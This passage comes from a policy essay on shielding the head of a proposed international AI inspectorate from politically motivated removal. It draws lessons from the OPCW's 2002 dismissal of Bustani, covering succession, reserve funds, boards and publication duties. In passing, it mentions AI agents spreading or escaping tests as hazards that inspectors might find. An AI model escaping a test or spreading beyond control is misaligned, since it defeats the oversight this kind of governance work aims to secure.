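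The choice of deputy therefore matters. In 2002 John Gee, whom Washington wanted as acting head, took over when Bustani left. An AI body could set the order of succession when it appoints the head and forbid changes while a removal case is open. If the head were American, for example, the first deputy could come from a country that does not host a leading developer, so that neither the United States nor its rival would gain from the head's absence.

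Reinstatement matters mainly if the dismissal took effect before the ruling. Under its statute, the ILO tribunal can order an organisation to undo a decision, or award money if that is not possible or advisable. Returning to the job is rarely advisable once someone else has signed a four-year contract. Bustani did not ask for reinstatement. If the treaty barred the members from appointing a permanent successor until the judges had ruled, the head could return without displacing anyone.

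Reinstatement can return a guilty person to office, as may have happened in the Latvian case. The governments whose companies the body inspects might also no longer cooperate with a returning head. Even so, reinstatement would deny a government the main benefit of an unlawful dismissal, which is a new head, whereas €50,000 in damages did not.

A much simpler safeguard is a clause like the one UNESCO adopted, in both the treaty and the head's contract, that names the court. The clause should also cover suspension, abolition of the post and refusal to pay the head's salary, because a government that cannot obtain a dismissal may try one of these instead.

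### Protecting the budget

A head who wins in court still needs money to run the organisation. If the United States had withheld its dues, roughly €13 million a year, during the 15 months between Bustani's removal and the judgment in his case, the OPCW would have lost about €16 million, more than a quarter of a year's spending. A reserve fund of that size would have let the members refuse the American demand to remove him without closing the inspectorate, at least for a while.

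Governments dislike such reserves because the money sits idle. The OPCW had to return late payments to its members as a surplus. An AI body would need a larger reserve if it relied on very few payers. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, only the Council's members pay. If the United States and China paid equal shares, the body would need a reserve of half its annual budget to cover the loss of either country's payment for a year.

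Rosenbacke and colleagues propose capping each contributor at 20% of the funding and collecting two years of funding before the first judgement. Under this cap, if the largest contributor stopped paying for two years, the reviewer would lose at most 40% of one year's budget. The contributors would be AI companies and investors, so the companies under review would provide much of the money. A pooled account makes it harder for one company to buy a favourable judgement, but all of them would benefit from a cheap and passive reviewer. States could apply the same cap to an inspectorate if countries without large AI industries agreed to pay more than they otherwise would.

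Penalties for late payment would be harder to use. In April 2002 the United States was far from the two years of arrears at which an OPCW member loses its vote. A stricter rule, such as suspending the vote after six months, would probably affect mainly poor countries, since most of the states that apparently lost their vote in 2002 were not large contributors. In a council of two, suspending one member's vote would give its rival control, and no government would sign a treaty that allowed this. The reserve fund is the better safeguard because it works without punishing anyone.

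### Several decision-makers, and a duty to publish

Governments could also give the most important decisions to a board. With five or seven members, removing any one person would achieve less, and a hostile government would have to win several disputes in a row. At the ICC, the judges issue the warrants, so replacing the prosecutor did not cancel them. But a determined government can also target several members of a group, as the United States did when it sanctioned nine of the court's judges.

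A board can be slow or deadlocked. Khrushchev's plan to replace the UN Secretary-General with three people would have let each bloc veto any action. Governments might similarly fill an AI board with one American, one Chinese and the rest split between their two camps. Some AI decisions cannot wait for a compromise, because a training run may finish or an agent may spread within days.

One solution is to split the powers between a single head and a board. The head could order a short pause, and the board would decide by majority whether to extend it. This resembles the 30-day limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, with the board in place of the Council. Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an emergency stop that only an independent body can extend. Their rule that a majority of members may remove another member doesn't specify any grounds, so four of seven members could expel a persistent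 dissenter. The grounds and hearing for removing a member should be the same as for the head.

A duty to publish technical findings would protect the findings rather than the official. It would not have saved Bustani in 2002, because he was not about to release any particular finding. But governments would gain less by removing a head, because the successor would have to publish the same results. The duty would also take some pressure off the head. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Director-General decides whether to publish detailed evidence, so a government that wants to keep it secret has one person to persuade or threaten. If the treaty required publication within a fixed time, the Director-General could truthfully say that the decision was not theirs to make.

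The duty to publish should cover dissents. The OPCW's Douma report left out a consultation with toxicologists, and the inspectors who objected had no official way to put their view on record. An AI inspectorate could publish each minority opinion next to the main finding, with or without the inspector's name. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose also publishing the reviewed organisation's unedited reply next to the judgement. Readers could then see whether a disagreement concerned the evidence or the wording.

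Secrecy limits this safeguard more in AI than in most fields. Publishing how a model helped someone make a weapon, or how an agent escaped a test, could help others do the same. Companies would also refuse access to inspectors who might reveal the companies' methods. A short public version could state the conclusion, the inspectors' confidence in it, the number of dissents and the reasons for withholding the rest. Outside reviewers with clearance could check that the short version matched the full one. This check would be worth little if governments chose the reviewers after a dispute had begun.

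### Removing a head who deserves it

Safeguards against removal protect bad heads as well as good ones. This matters more for an AI body than for most organisations, because a careless or corrupt head might allow a dangerous system or cause large losses by stopping a harmless one. Khan's removal shows that members sometimes need to act against an official whom a powerful government is also attacking. A rule that made them wait until the attacks stopped would have left the staff who complained at risk for years.

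Members can often correct a decision without dismissing the person who made it. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions, and emergency limits lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Members then have less need to remove a head for poor judgement, so the treaty can set stricter conditions for dismissal. However, the veto also allows a government to protect its own companies by blocking every inconvenient decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose recording and publishing who overrode a supervisor and why, for every override. Applying the same rule to governments would at least make a veto embarrassing.

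The 2003 judgment does not address honest incompetence. To deal with it, the treaty could provide for one review in the middle of the head's term. Outside auditors would assess management against targets the members had set in advance, and only a failing report would allow a vote on dismissal. Such a review would probably have criticised Bustani's budgets. He might even have been dismissed, but on published grounds and after a chance to respond. But governments could set impossible targets or underfund the body so that its head failed to meet them, as Bustani accused the large contributors of doing.

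### Whether the host states would join

The United States opposes even bodies much weaker than an inspectorate. According to the Inquirer, the US representative said during the debate on the UN panel, "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies." Before the September summit, President Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage, VOA reported. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

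A government that is unwilling to join any inspectorate is unlikely to join one whose head it cannot dismiss. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN on behalf of 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists on expert panels need freedom from political influence, but that governments use their work only if it takes account of political realities. By the same reasoning, a treaty that fully protected the head might have no important members.

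Rivalry could also help protect the head. If Washington and Beijing did agree to inspections, each would worry that the other might control the inspectors, and a head whom neither could remove alone would reassure both. Germany similarly insisted on a neutral bureau before it would join the metre treaty in 1875. This protection depends on whether each government fears the other's influence over the head more than it fears the head's independence. The draft by Scher and colleagues reduces both fears by letting the two countries verify each other with their own inspectors and intelligence services, and by giving both of them all the Technical Body's information.

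That solution helps other countries less. A country outside the Council would have no vote on recalling the Director-General. It could take part in inspections, but only American and Chinese inspectors would approve training runs, and the draft promises all the Technical Body's information only to those two countries. Countries outside the Council would therefore depend more on the Technical Body's honesty, and they would have the strongest reason to refuse to sign unless the Director-General could be removed only for cause. The two host states could agree to this without giving up much, since they would keep their vetoes.

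### Defunding, ignoring or leaving the body

A government that cannot remove a protected head may refuse to deal with that person, as the Soviet Union did with UN Secretary-General Trygve Lie, who resigned. It can also deny visas, delay inspections or stop sharing intelligence. The treaty can reduce the effect by letting inspectors act under standing rules without the head's signature, but it cannot force a government to cooperate with the head.

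Withdrawal by a member state is the hardest to prevent. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state would have to give 12 months' notice and let others remove or disable its large clusters of AI chips. If it then tried to build a superhuman system, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Such threats are less credible against the United States or China than against a smaller country.

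The notice period would still be useful in a dispute over the head. If the judges had to rule within three months, the ruling would come long before a withdrawal took effect, and the departing government could cancel its withdrawal without losing face if it won. During that year the inspectors would keep their access, at least formally, and the duty to publish would apply to whatever they found.
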